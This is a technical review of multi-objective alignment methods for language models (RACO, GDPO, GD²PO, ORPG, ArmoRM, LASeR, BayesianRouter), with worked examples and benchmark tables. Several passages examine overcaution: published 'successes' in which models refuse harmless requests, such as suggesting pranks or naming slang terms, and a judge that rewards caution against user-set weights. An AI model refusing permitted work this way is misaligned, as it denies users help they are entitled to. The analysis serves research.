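RACO's main summarization experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human labelers judged which summary in each pair was better in quality, and the shorter one was automatically labeled better for conciseness. The two objectives conflicted in 60% of the pairs. When quality had 80% of the weight, RACO and two rival methods all improved a Llama model's quality score, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

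Despite this result, RACO still had to trade quality against conciseness on pairs where the two disagree. Each score is the average of σ(log-probability of the preferred summary − log-probability of the other). When the objectives disagree on a pair, its two scores add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Both averages can therefore rise together only through gains on pairs where the objectives agree. RACO apparently learned more from those pairs than the methods it was compared with, which is useful.

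In the experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the same two rivals on four models. RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, but as few as 43% with 80% on harmlessness. However, GPT-5.1 had instructions to put harmlessness first, whatever weights the user had set, so a method that stays cautious when the user has asked for helpfulness will score well.

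Two of the published examples, both from models trained with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, show why this matters. In one, a user plans to break the brakes on an annoying person's bike. AMoPO, a competing method, calls this "a great plan", while RACO tells the user not to do it. Almost everyone would prefer RACO's answer. In the other, a user asks for slang terms for adult films. Both competing methods list some, while RACO declines at length and offers film criticism terms instead. Chen and colleagues count this as a success too, but a user who had put 80% of the weight on helpfulness could reasonably see it as the wrong answer.

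### Per-reward normalisation

GD²PO does use reward scores, and it builds on a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If there are several rewards, the simplest approach is to add up the scores before computing the advantage. *GDPO*, from NVIDIA, shows that this can hide how much better one response scored than another. Suppose a group has two responses, and two rewards each give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one response fails both tests, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other passes one test or both.

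GDPO therefore normalises each reward separately and then adds the advantages. The response that passes one test now gets 0.71, and the one that passes both gets 1.41. Normalising each reward separately also stops a reward from dominating just because its scores cover a wider range.

Normalising each reward within a group supplies the common scale that raw scores lack, but it involves a value judgement that a typical difference in one quality matters as much as a typical difference in another. Suppose response A leads B by 3 points on helpfulness, and B leads A by 0.1 on safety. A plain sum puts A ahead by 2.9. After normalisation, A has 0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for safety, B has the reverse, and both totals are zero. In a group of two, any lead on one reward counts as much as any lead on the other. Larger groups keep more information, but normalisation still measures each lead against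 the spread of that reward's scores in the group.

Developers can multiply the normalised advantages by weights, but the weights may not determine which objective the model prioritises. The GDPO researchers trained a maths model to give correct answers of no more than 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. At 0.75 and 0.5, the model still satisfied the length limit because doing so was much easier than answering correctly.

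### GD²PO: leaving out the disputed responses

After GDPO has normalised the rewards, a response's advantages can still cancel when it adds them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, a June paper from Alibaba's Qwen application team, remove such responses from training. Their "hard" filter drops any response that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. A softer filter computes

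|Σ w A| / Σ |w A|,

where A is the advantage on each reward and w is that reward's weight. The ratio is 1 if the advantages all point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. Training keeps a response only if its ratio is above a threshold. At 0.8, the value in the main helpfulness and safety tests, a response with a conflict survives only if one weighted advantage is more than nine times the other.

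The table uses invented advantages for four answers to the question about exceeding the packet dose of a painkiller.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Ratio | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, gives the figure | 1.2 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | No |
| Guarded, refers to a pharmacist | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 | No |
| Gives the figure, warning signs and a helpline | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
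| Muddled and partly wrong | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 1 | Yes |

Training then encourages the third answer and discourages the fourth. GD²PO also multiplies the update for each prompt by the fraction of responses it kept, here one half, so prompts that cause more disagreement have less influence.

The hard filter lets the model learn from a response only when all the rewards agree. This works well for error disagreements but doesn't resolve value disagreements. The model doesn't learn directly from either the frank answer or the guarded one, so the balance between them depends mostly on its earlier behavior and on what it learns from other responses.

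The weights w set the priority of each reward, and Liu and colleagues set them all to 1. The hard filter ignores the weights when it decides what to drop, so a reward with a tiny weight affects that decision as much as any other. GD²PO can therefore change which trade-off training reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. Compared with the weighted sum, it gives up large gains on an important reward whenever they come with a small loss on a minor one.

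The measured effects are modest. On helpfulness and safety, the average score for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 5.60 with GDPO to 5.70 with the hard filter, and for a smaller Llama model from 5.76 to 5.81. When eight responses were sampled per prompt instead of four, GDPO also reached 5.70 on Qwen, and the hard filter scored 5.72. The training reward was also used to measure success, as with Meta's hearts.

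The researchers also tracked how often the rewards disagreed about a response. When they trained models to call software tools, the rewards for some models conflicted often early in training and rarely later. The helpfulness and safety rewards conflicted throughout training, as one would expect of a disagreement over values.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for pranks to play on a neighbour. The GDPO model's response allows safe, harmless pranks but suggests none. The GD²PO model's response advises against pranks altogether and proposes a block party. Liu and colleagues prefer the GD²PO response because it sets a clear boundary, but many people would call it a needless refusal.

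### ORPG: coordination and a stated priority

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) computes a separate gradient for each of two rewards and treats them differently depending on whether they conflict.

If the gradients conflict, ORPG uses the developer's stated priority to choose which to project. It projects both, as PCGrad does, when the objectives have equal standing. When one objective is primary, it projects only the other objective's gradient. In the example with g1 and g2, the resulting update is (0.8, 1.4) for equal standing, (1, 1) if helpfulness is primary, and (0.3, 1.4) if safety is primary.

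Even when the gradients are compatible, the longer one can dominate a plain sum. ORPG moves partway towards a mixture in which each gradient contributes in proportion to the square root of its length, and moves further when their directions agree more closely. Suppose one gradient is nine times as long as the other and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, close to the values Fang and colleagues measured for much of training. With their settings, the ratio of the two contributions falls from 9:1 to about 7:1. The combined gradient keeps the length of the plain sum, so the method can't improve results simply by taking bigger steps.

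Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on helpfulness and safety, treating the two as equally important. ORPG scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, well above GDPO's 5.17 and 6.44. GD²PO scored almost the same as GDPO, at 5.17 and 6.46, which casts some doubt on how much GD²PO's filter adds. They also removed the parts of ORPG one at a time.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
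|---|---|---|
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| Without conflict projection | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Without coordination of compatible gradients | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Without either (plain sum of gradients) | 5.193 | 6.695 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from coordinating gradients that didn't conflict. Full ORPG had no conflicts in the first 66 of its 100 steps, and conflicts affected 19% of updates after that. The two versions without coordination had none, so they followed the same rule throughout, and the small differences between them must be due to chance.

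This need not contradict the persistent conflict that Liu and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things. GD²PO counts individual responses on which the rewards disagree. ORPG compares gradients averaged over a batch, which can agree even when the rewards disagree on many of the responses in it. Most of the training prompts were ordinary instructions, for which a better answer can easily score higher on both rewards. A rule for conflicting gradients may therefore never apply to the few prompts, such as the painkiller question, where people disagree about what the model should do.

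ORPG's training settings list its priority as either "symmetric" or "correctness priority", next to reward weights of 1 and 1. The setting is easy to read but covers only conflicts. The coordination rule also shifts influence towards the objective with the shorter gradient. In the 9:1 example, this affects the balance as much as giving that objective about 1.27 times the weight of the other.

In a second experiment, on maths, correctness had priority over keeping answers short. The table gives average results on five sets of problems.

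| Version | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.5 | 3,165 |
| GDPO | 59.4 | 1,392 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 66.0 | 2,400 |
| Coordination only | 65.5 | 2,457 |
| Priority projection only | 66.2 | 2,448 |
| Full ORPG | 66.7 | 2,554 |

Adding the priority rule to coordination raised accuracy by 1.2 points and made answers about 100 tokens longer, shifting the trade-off in the direction the developer asked for. But the plain sum of gradients was already 6.7 points more accurate than GDPO. All four gradient versions compared lengths only among correct answers, so a short wrong answer earned no credit for being short. This restriction probably did more than the projection to put correctness first, although the gradient versions also differ from GDPO in other ways.

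No projection guarantees steady progress. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies two-sided projection to AI agents, points out that the calculation holds only near the current parameters. Because training takes finite steps based on noisy estimates, an objective that is protected in theory can still get worse.

### A priority order that leaves the sum unchanged

A stated priority can also have less effect than it appears to. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Chinese retailer JD.com that picks out technical terms on product pages and explains them. Its designers rank basic abilities, such as accuracy and completeness, above user preferences, such as clicks and likes. The system takes the gradients in that order and removes from each one any component that lies along the earlier ones. This produces a set of perpendicular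 axes, and the system then rewrites the summed gradient in terms of them.

According to the published equations, rewriting the gradients along orthogonal axes leaves their sum unchanged. With g1 = (1, 0) first in the order and g2 = (−0.5, 1), the axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sum is still (0.5, 1). A projection that protected g1 would have given (1, 1). The order matters only in a later stage, which limits how far the update may move along each axis. Because the order alone does not protect g1, judging how far accuracy took priority over clicks would require examining those limits. Mao and colleagues report better results than GDPO, with completeness of 94.1% against 87.6%.

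## ArmoRM: a learned gate weighs 19 objectives for each prompt

With RACO and ORPG, a person states a weight or a priority, even if the training step then modifies it. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, rates each response on 19 objectives and uses a small network, instead of a person's setting, to weight them for each prompt. The network learned this weighting from about a million preference pairs.

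ArmoRM is short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced it because ordinary reward models output a score without showing what contributed to it. If a developer knew that 40% of a response's score came from its helpfulness and 60% from its length, they could tell that the reward model was biased towards long answers and correct it.

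### Nineteen ratings from one language model

A preference pair records only which response won, so a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as one rated 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues therefore trained ArmoRM on the ratings themselves, which they took from eight datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
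| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Whether the response is safe |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | A judge's rating |
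| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own (shares instruction following with UltraFeedback) |

Helpfulness appears twice because its ratings come from two datasets with different judges and rubrics. About 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues kept the two ratings separate, which avoids treating them as a single standard. Only one of the 19 objectives is specifically about safety, while five are about code.

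The team started from an existing Llama-3 8B reward model and removed its output layer. For a prompt x and a response y, what remains produces a long list of numbers, f(x, y), which is the model's final internal state. A new linear layer W turns this list into 19 predicted ratings. Training adjusts W to minimise

‖W f(x, y) − r‖²,

the squared distance between the predictions and the real ratings r. The researchers first rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". Most examples have ratings from only one dataset, so training ignores the missing ones. The language model itself stayed frozen, which reduced this stage to a linear regression that ran on an ordinary processor.

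### Removing the preference for length

Most of the 19 ratings rise with verbosity, so any weighted average of them favours long answers. The gate can't correct this, because its weights are never negative. Wang and colleagues instead adjust each rating before the gate uses it:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity.

They choose each objective's λᵢ so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with the verbosity rating across the responses in UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, a long answer rated 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.70 for verbosity drops to 0.45, while a shorter one rated 0.72 and 0.40 drops to 0.52 and now scores higher.

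The correction works on average, but each λ is the same for every prompt, so the model penalises a long answer to a question that needs one as much as a padded answer to a simple question. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, later found almost no bias for or against length in ArmoRM, but tested only three pairs of responses.

### The gate and its loss

The gate is a network with three hidden layers. Its input is f(x), the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before any response. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into non-negative ones that add up to 1, converts its output into 19 weights g₁ to g₁₉. The score of a response is

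R = g₁(x) r′₁ + g₂(x) r′₂ + … + g₁₉(x) r′₁₉.

To train the gate, Wang and colleagues freeze everything else and minimise

gate loss = −log σ( β (R_chosen − R_rejected) ).

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with a multiplier β, which training also adjusts. β starts at 100 because the gaps between scores are tiny. Nadaf weighted all 19 objectives equally and measured average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 between the scores of the two responses in a pair. A gap of 0.02 multiplied by 100 is 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

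The ratings thus determine what each objective measures, and the preference pairs determine how much it counts.

### Results on RewardBench, then and now

RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The table compares ArmoRM with the Llama-3 8B model it was built on, with a much larger model from NVIDIA, and with a version of ArmoRM whose 19 weights are learned but the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues added the last comparison in the published version of their paper.

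| Category | Bradley–Terry model (8B) | ArmoRM with fixed weights | ArmoRM with the gate | NVIDIA's model (340B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Ordinary chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Difficult chat | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| Older test sets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 67.4 |

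ArmoRM nearly matched a model more than 40 times its size. The gate accounts for 4.1 points of ArmoRM's 5.4-point lead over the Bradley–Terry model, and the other changes account for 1.3.

Wang and colleagues argue, as Mixture of Judges does, that fixed weights are too rigid. They want safety to count for much less on a maths problem than on a prompt that could easily lead to an unsafe response. The gate raised accuracy by 4.8 points on reasoning, which includes maths and code, and by 14.5 on difficult chat questions. It lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on ordinary chat and raised it by only 2 on safety, a smaller gain than one might expect from the argument for context-dependent weights.

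The benchmark has since become too easy. Liu and colleagues list ArmoRM at 90.4 and one of their own models at 97.8. On the harder RewardBench 2, their model scores 86.5 and ArmoRM 66.5. Both models have 8 billion parameters, but theirs is a plain Bradley–Terry model with no gate and far more carefully selected data, so better data has since contributed more than the gate did in 2024.

RewardBench also became a poor guide to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores agreed less for other developers' models than for their own, possibly because those developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also used reward models to train policies. Reward models scoring from 49.8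 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave similarly good results, as long as they suited the policy and the training prompts. ArmoRM's score is near the top of that range, so a gain of a few points on a benchmark might not have made much difference to a policy.

Some of the newest systems use written instructions again. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a language model a file of evaluation procedures, including rules for resolving conflicts in the evidence, along with rubrics, answer keys and programs to consult as needed. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2 with this method, compared with 81.1 without the file.

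### When the helpfulness weight passes 0.6

Suppose that only two objectives matter, helpfulness with weight w and safety with weight 1 − w. For the painkiller question, response 1 gives the figure and response 2 refers the user to a pharmacist. Response 1 leads by 2 points on helpfulness and trails by 3 on safety, so its overall lead is

2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3.

The lead is zero when w is 0.6. Response 2 wins by 0.05 if the gate outputs 0.59, and response 1 wins by the same margin if it outputs 0.61. The ratings are the same in both cases and may be perfectly accurate.

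Training moves w according to which response the dataset marks as preferred. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and β is 1. The table shows the result of one training step for each possible label. (With two objectives, the softmax gives w = σ(a), where a is the difference between the gate's two raw outputs. The step changes a by the size of the gradient.)

| Preferred response in the data | Loss before the step | New helpfulness weight | New lead of response 1 | Winner |
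|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 (gives the figure) | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.43 | Response 1 |
| Response 2 (refers to a pharmacist) | 0.47 | 0.38 | −1.08 | Response 2 |

The same thing happens with 19 objectives. Let dₖ be the preferred response's lead on objective k and D its overall lead with the current weights. One step of training changes the gate's raw output for objective k in proportion to

gₖ (dₖ − D).

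Training therefore gives more weight to objectives on which the preferred response leads by more than it currently does overall, and less weight to the rest. The formula does not depend on what an objective measures. If the preferred response had the same lead on helpfulness and on the number of exclamation marks, both objectives would gain weight.

When a disagreement comes from an error, this is what a developer should want, because the gate learns to rely on the objectives that identify correct answers. For the painkiller question, the gate learns weights that reflect the labellers' own standard.

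### Priorities from ten pooled datasets

The labels come from ten preference datasets. UltraFeedback supplies 340,000 pairs, about a third of the total. A collection for the Prometheus 2 judge supplies 200,000, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF supplies 157,000. One maths dataset has 2,400. Wang and colleagues give most of the sizes but don't discuss how they chose the balance between datasets.

That balance can decide a case like the painkiller question. Suppose the pool has 400 such pairs, and the gate can't tell their prompts apart. One dataset has 300 of them and always prefers response 1, while another has 100 and always prefers response 2. With β still at 1, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance that response 1 wins is 75%, so

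σ(5w − 3) = 0.75, which gives w = 0.82.

Response 1 wins. If the sizes of the two datasets are swapped, w falls to 0.38 and response 2 wins. With 200 pairs each, w settles at exactly 0.6 and the two responses tie. The number of pairs each group of annotators happened to label determines the priority of safety over helpfulness. Nobody wrote that priority down, and a developer who added a large new dataset to improve the model's maths could change it by accident.

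In practice, a gate may well distinguish some of the prompts, because datasets differ in subject and style. It could then learn to apply one dataset's standard to prompts that resemble that dataset's. This would make it more accurate on held-out pairs from the same pool, but the standard applied to a new user's question would depend on which dataset's prompts the question resembled.

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for fixed weights. If a rule doesn't rate preferred responses above rejected ones, the Bradley–Terry loss hardly changes its weight, so a weight that starts near zero stays there. They consider such rules uninformative and propose giving less weight to rules with high entropy, whose ratings are spread evenly over the scale. For ten safety rules tested on one dataset, entropy had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy at picking the preferred response.

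This is a sensible way to handle a rule that a judge applies almost at random. But a rule can also fail to predict the labels because the annotators didn't care about it. If they ignored privacy, a privacy rule would get little weight even if its ratings were accurate. A learned weight measures how well an objective predicts past choices, which may differ from how much anyone thinks it should count.

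### A gate that reads only the prompt

The gate's only input is the prompt, so every response to that prompt gets the same 19 weights. This prevents the inversion in Llama 2's rule, which could use different scores for two responses to the same prompt. The gate also adds almost no computation, since the language model has to process the prompt anyway.

The drawback is that the gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so it can't raise the safety weight when a response is unsafe. Suppose it gives safety a weight of 0.1 and helpfulness 0.9 on a prompt that looks harmless, such as a question about famous court cases. If one response includes working instructions for a crime and is rated completely unsafe, it loses only 0.1 to a response rated completely safe, and a helpfulness lead of 0.12 is enough to make up for that. ArmoRM's gate does the same job as Llama 2's risk tag, with continuous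 weights instead of a yes-or-no label, but ArmoRM has no equivalent of the 0.15 threshold that Llama 2 used for such cases.

### Reading the 19 weights

ArmoRM is much easier to inspect than most learned systems. Its gate sets 19 coefficients per prompt, one for each named objective, whereas a gate in Evolutionary Soups sets thousands of groups of coefficients for one answer. Some later routers choose among experts that have no names. ArmoRM's score is exactly the sum of each objective's rating times its coefficient, so a developer can see how much each objective contributed, or replace the coefficients and recompute the score. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to check and steer the model, but they report no experiment in which they changed the coefficients.

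Their model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, includes code for reading the coefficients and shows the three largest for one prompt, "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?":

- code complexity, 0.199;
- verbosity, −0.109;
- instruction following, 0.079.

The negative coefficient comes from the length correction. The largest coefficient, for code complexity, is harder to explain because the question has nothing to do with code. Training ignored missing ratings, so ArmoRM learned to predict code complexity only from CodeUltraFeedback, and it is unclear what that prediction measures for a list of synonyms.

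The model's structure may explain this. Each rating is a linear function of the same internal state, so a weighted sum of the ratings is too. With fixed weights, the 19 objectives therefore reduce to a single output layer like that of an ordinary reward model. The gate in effect builds a different output layer for each prompt, and it can use any objective that helps predict the labels, whatever its name. "Code complexity" may have been useful for predicting the labels on short factual questions. This example shows that an objective's name doesn't always explain its weight, though it is only one prompt and the coefficients may be more intuitive on others.

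As with Meta's reward weights, a large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence, so anyone interpreting the weights needs to look at the ratings too.

Li and colleagues call the gate opaque because its nonlinear layers obscure the importance of each rule. This is a fair criticism of how the gate computes its weights, but anyone who runs the model can see the weights themselves.

ArmoRM's ratings may also reflect preferences that none of its 19 labels mention. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, Google's family of open models. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models, which favoured words about relationships. The researchers traced the difference to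 the original language models. ArmoRM's ratings and gate both depend on a frozen Llama model, so they could reflect a similar preference.

### The missing test

ArmoRM's handling of the painkiller question depends on how the gate sets its weights when helpfulness and safety favour different responses, but neither version of Wang and colleagues' paper reports this. Their diagram of the model shows coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 on two objectives, which must be illustrative because the gate's weights can't add up to more than 1. The benchmark results measure how often the final verdict matches a label, so they give little information about the weights behind it.

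In the closest study, from April 2026, Nadaf examines ArmoRM's internal workings on about 695 pairs from RewardBench and finds that the parts of the network that contribute most to the score vary more between helpfulness, safety and correctness in ArmoRM than in a reward model with a single output. But Nadaf averages the directions of the 19 objectives to get one direction to analyse. This gives each objective a weight of 1/19 instead of the weight the gate would assign.

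Nadaf also tests whether ArmoRM represents different qualities in ways that conflict. For each of four qualities (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity), Nadaf finds a direction in the model's internal state, then measures the cosine between each pair of directions. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical, and a negative cosine means they point in opposing directions. The cosines range from 0.341 to 0.954, so no pair counts as conflicting.

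Two qualities can have broadly aligned directions and still often disagree about which response is better. A cosine of 0.341 corresponds to an angle of 70 degrees. If the differences between responses were spread evenly over all directions, two qualities at that angle would favour opposite responses in 70/180, or 39%, of pairs. Real differences are not spread so evenly, so the actual rate may differ. When the qualities disagree, which response scores higher depends on the weights.

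A direct test would be easy to run, because the model and the code for reading its gate are public. A researcher could collect prompts like the painkiller question, have ArmoRM rate a frank and a guarded answer to each, and calculate the safety weight at which the higher-scoring answer changes. Comparing that threshold with the gate's actual safety weight would show which answer the gate's weighting favors and by how much.

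## LASeR and BayesianRouter: a bandit picks one reward model per query

ArmoRM's gate gives every objective a share of the score, while other routers pick one reward model for each input. A simple 2024 router picks by matching each prompt to a subject area. LASeR and BayesianRouter instead learn which reward model to pick during policy training, based on how training went after earlier picks.

### One small reward model per domain

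In *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) treated five preference datasets as five domains. For their main design, RODOS, they trained a small reward model on each dataset and a router that sends each prompt to the model for its domain. Two variants use less memory. MoRE puts the router and experts inside one model, and ARLISS keeps a single language model and swaps adapters.

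| Method | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One larger reward model, no router | 435 | 69.7 |
| MoRE | 207 | 69.6 |
| RODOS | 1,110 | 70.0 |
| ARLISS | 197 | 69.8 |

The researchers count differences below 2 points as ties, so routing didn't make the scores more accurate. The gains were practical, since ARLISS is less than half the size of the single model, and a developer who adds a domain to RODOS trains only one more small model and the router, not the whole system. Routing to the right expert can't help if that expert is poor. On a sentence-completion dataset, every method scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

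One of the five domains is an Anthropic dataset that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. A router of this kind would probably send the painkiller question to the reward model trained on that dataset, which would then rank the frank and guarded answers. Because the router selects by subject, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is left to a single reward model.

### LinUCB in LASeR

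In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each play. In reward-model routing, the machines are the reward models and the information is the prompt.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, applied this to a pool of four 7-billion-parameter models. Each training step handles a batch of 16 prompts:

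1. The policy's internal states at the end of each prompt are averaged into one list of numbers, c.
2. The bandit picks one reward model for the whole batch.
3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen model scores them, and LASeR forms 10 preference pairs per prompt.
4. The policy trains on those pairs.
5. The bandit receives a payout, r, and updates its estimate for the model it picked.

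LASeR uses a bandit algorithm called LinUCB, which picks the reward model k with the highest value of

c·θ_k + α √(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c), where θ_k = A_k⁻¹ b_k.

The first term is the payout that LinUCB expects from model k on this batch. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large if LinUCB has rarely tried model k on similar prompts. The constant α sets how much exploration the developer wants. After each batch, only the chosen model's records change:

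A_k ← A_k + c cᵀ and b_k ← b_k + r c.

Suppose c is always the number 1, and each model's A starts at 1 and its b at 0. LinUCB has picked model 1 three times, for bandit rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and model 2 once, for 0.8. Model 1 now has A = 4 and b = 1.8, so its expected bandit reward is 0.45. Model 2 has A = 2 and b = 0.8, so its expected bandit reward is 0.40. If α is 0.5, the bonuses are 0.25 and 0.35, and LinUCB picks model 2, which it has tried less often. If α is 0.1, the bonuses shrink to 0.05 and 0.07, and it picks model 1.

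Nguyen and colleagues choose one model per batch because loading a different one for every prompt is slow. A batch size of 1 gave similar results but took much longer. For the chatbot conversations in WildChat, they fill each batch with prompts from one category: creative writing, analysis, coding, factual information or maths. The painkiller question would most likely count as factual, so it would share a reward model with 15 other factual questions, perhaps including one about the capital of Australia.

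The table compares different ways of using the same four reward models to train a Llama 3 8B policy, by average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks.

| Source of the preference labels | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 71.8 |
| Average of the four models' scores | 73.7 |
| A random model for each batch | 74.7 |
| The top model on RewardBench | 74.9 |
| Best single model in hindsight | 75.1 |
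| Only the pairs on which the models agree most | 75.4 |
| LASeR | 76.3 |

LASeR's lead is small but steady, since repeated runs varied by less than 0.3 points on each benchmark. On WildChat, a GPT-4o judge preferred LASeR's responses to those of the policy trained on the top RewardBench model in 56% of comparisons, and to those of the policy trained on averaged scores in 73%. Training with LASeR took about half as long as training with averaged scores.

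The bandit used Qwen's model for about half of the maths prompts and favoured two other models for creative writing, in line with their strengths on RewardBench, which it never had access to. Nguyen and colleagues then froze the bandit trained on WildChat and used it to train a fresh policy on the reasoning tasks. The policy scored 76.2%, almost the same as before. A developer can therefore reuse a trained bandit on new prompts without retraining it.

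### Thompson sampling in BayesianRouter

Wu and Lu presented BayesianRouter at ICLR 2026 and raised three objections to LASeR: prompts in one batch may need different reward models, LinUCB can settle on one model too early, and the bandit starts without information about what each model is good at. In their tests, LinUCB often ended up using the same reward model after a few batches.

BayesianRouter picks a model for each preference pair. A small language model reads the prompt and both responses and turns them into a list of numbers, h. For each reward model n, the router keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over a list of weights w_n, with mean μ_n and covariance Σ_n. Thompson sampling then works as follows:

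1. Draw one random w_n from each reward model's distribution.
2. Pick the reward model with the highest h·w_n.
3. Use its label to train the policy, and observe a payout r.

A reward model with a wide distribution sometimes draws a high value by luck, so the router keeps trying models it knows little about. The payouts then narrow and shift the distribution. With noise variance σ², the update sums over the pairs that went to model n:

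new Σ_n = (Σ_n⁻¹ + (1/σ²) Σ h hᵀ)⁻¹

new μ_n = new Σ_n × (Σ_n⁻¹ μ_n + (1/σ²) Σ r h).

(The plain Σ before h hᵀ and r h means "sum of".)

The starting values of μ_n come from an offline stage. Wu and Lu ran all four reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench and recorded which models agreed with each label. Whenever one model was right and another wrong, they trained the router to score the first higher, using the Bradley–Terry loss with reward models in place of responses. They also trained the router to predict whether each model would be right, which made use of the pairs on which all the models gave the same verdict.

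BayesianRouter gives this prior a lot of weight. Its variance is 0.02 and the noise variance is 1, so for an h of length 1 the prior counts as much as 50 observations. If the prior mean is 0.50, one bandit reward of 1 raises it only to 0.51. Without the offline stage, the mean starts at 0 with a variance of 1, and the same reward raises it to 0.50.

The next table gives the main results. The first three columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model, and the last two show accuracy on maths and general-knowledge questions.

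| Source of the preference labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.6 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-RM | 56.0 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 72.8 | 56.0 |
| GRM-Llama 3B | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| GRM-Gemma 2B | 59.5 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 60.4 | 52.5 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
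| Disputed pairs given less weight | 61.7 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 56.4 |
| Random choice | 58.4 | 52.5 | 61.2 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
| LASeR | 60.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| BayesianRouter, bandit only | 61.0 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 56.6 |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.6 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

BayesianRouter scores highest on all five benchmarks, but its leads over the best single model are small: two of 80 prompts on MT-Bench, seven of 500 on Arena-Hard, and about 15 of 1,319 on GSM8K. The five leads together are better evidence than any one of them. LASeR does worse than GRM-Llama on all five benchmarks here, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found it better than every single model in their pool. How much a bandit adds is still uncertain, because the pools and policies differ and each team found its own method the best.

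### The payout is a low DPO loss

Nobody labels the policy's new responses during training, so LASeR and BayesianRouter can't check whether the reward model they picked was right. Both instead compute the bandit's reward from the DPO loss, with a lower loss giving a higher reward, and rescale it to between 0 and 1 based on the range of earlier rewards.

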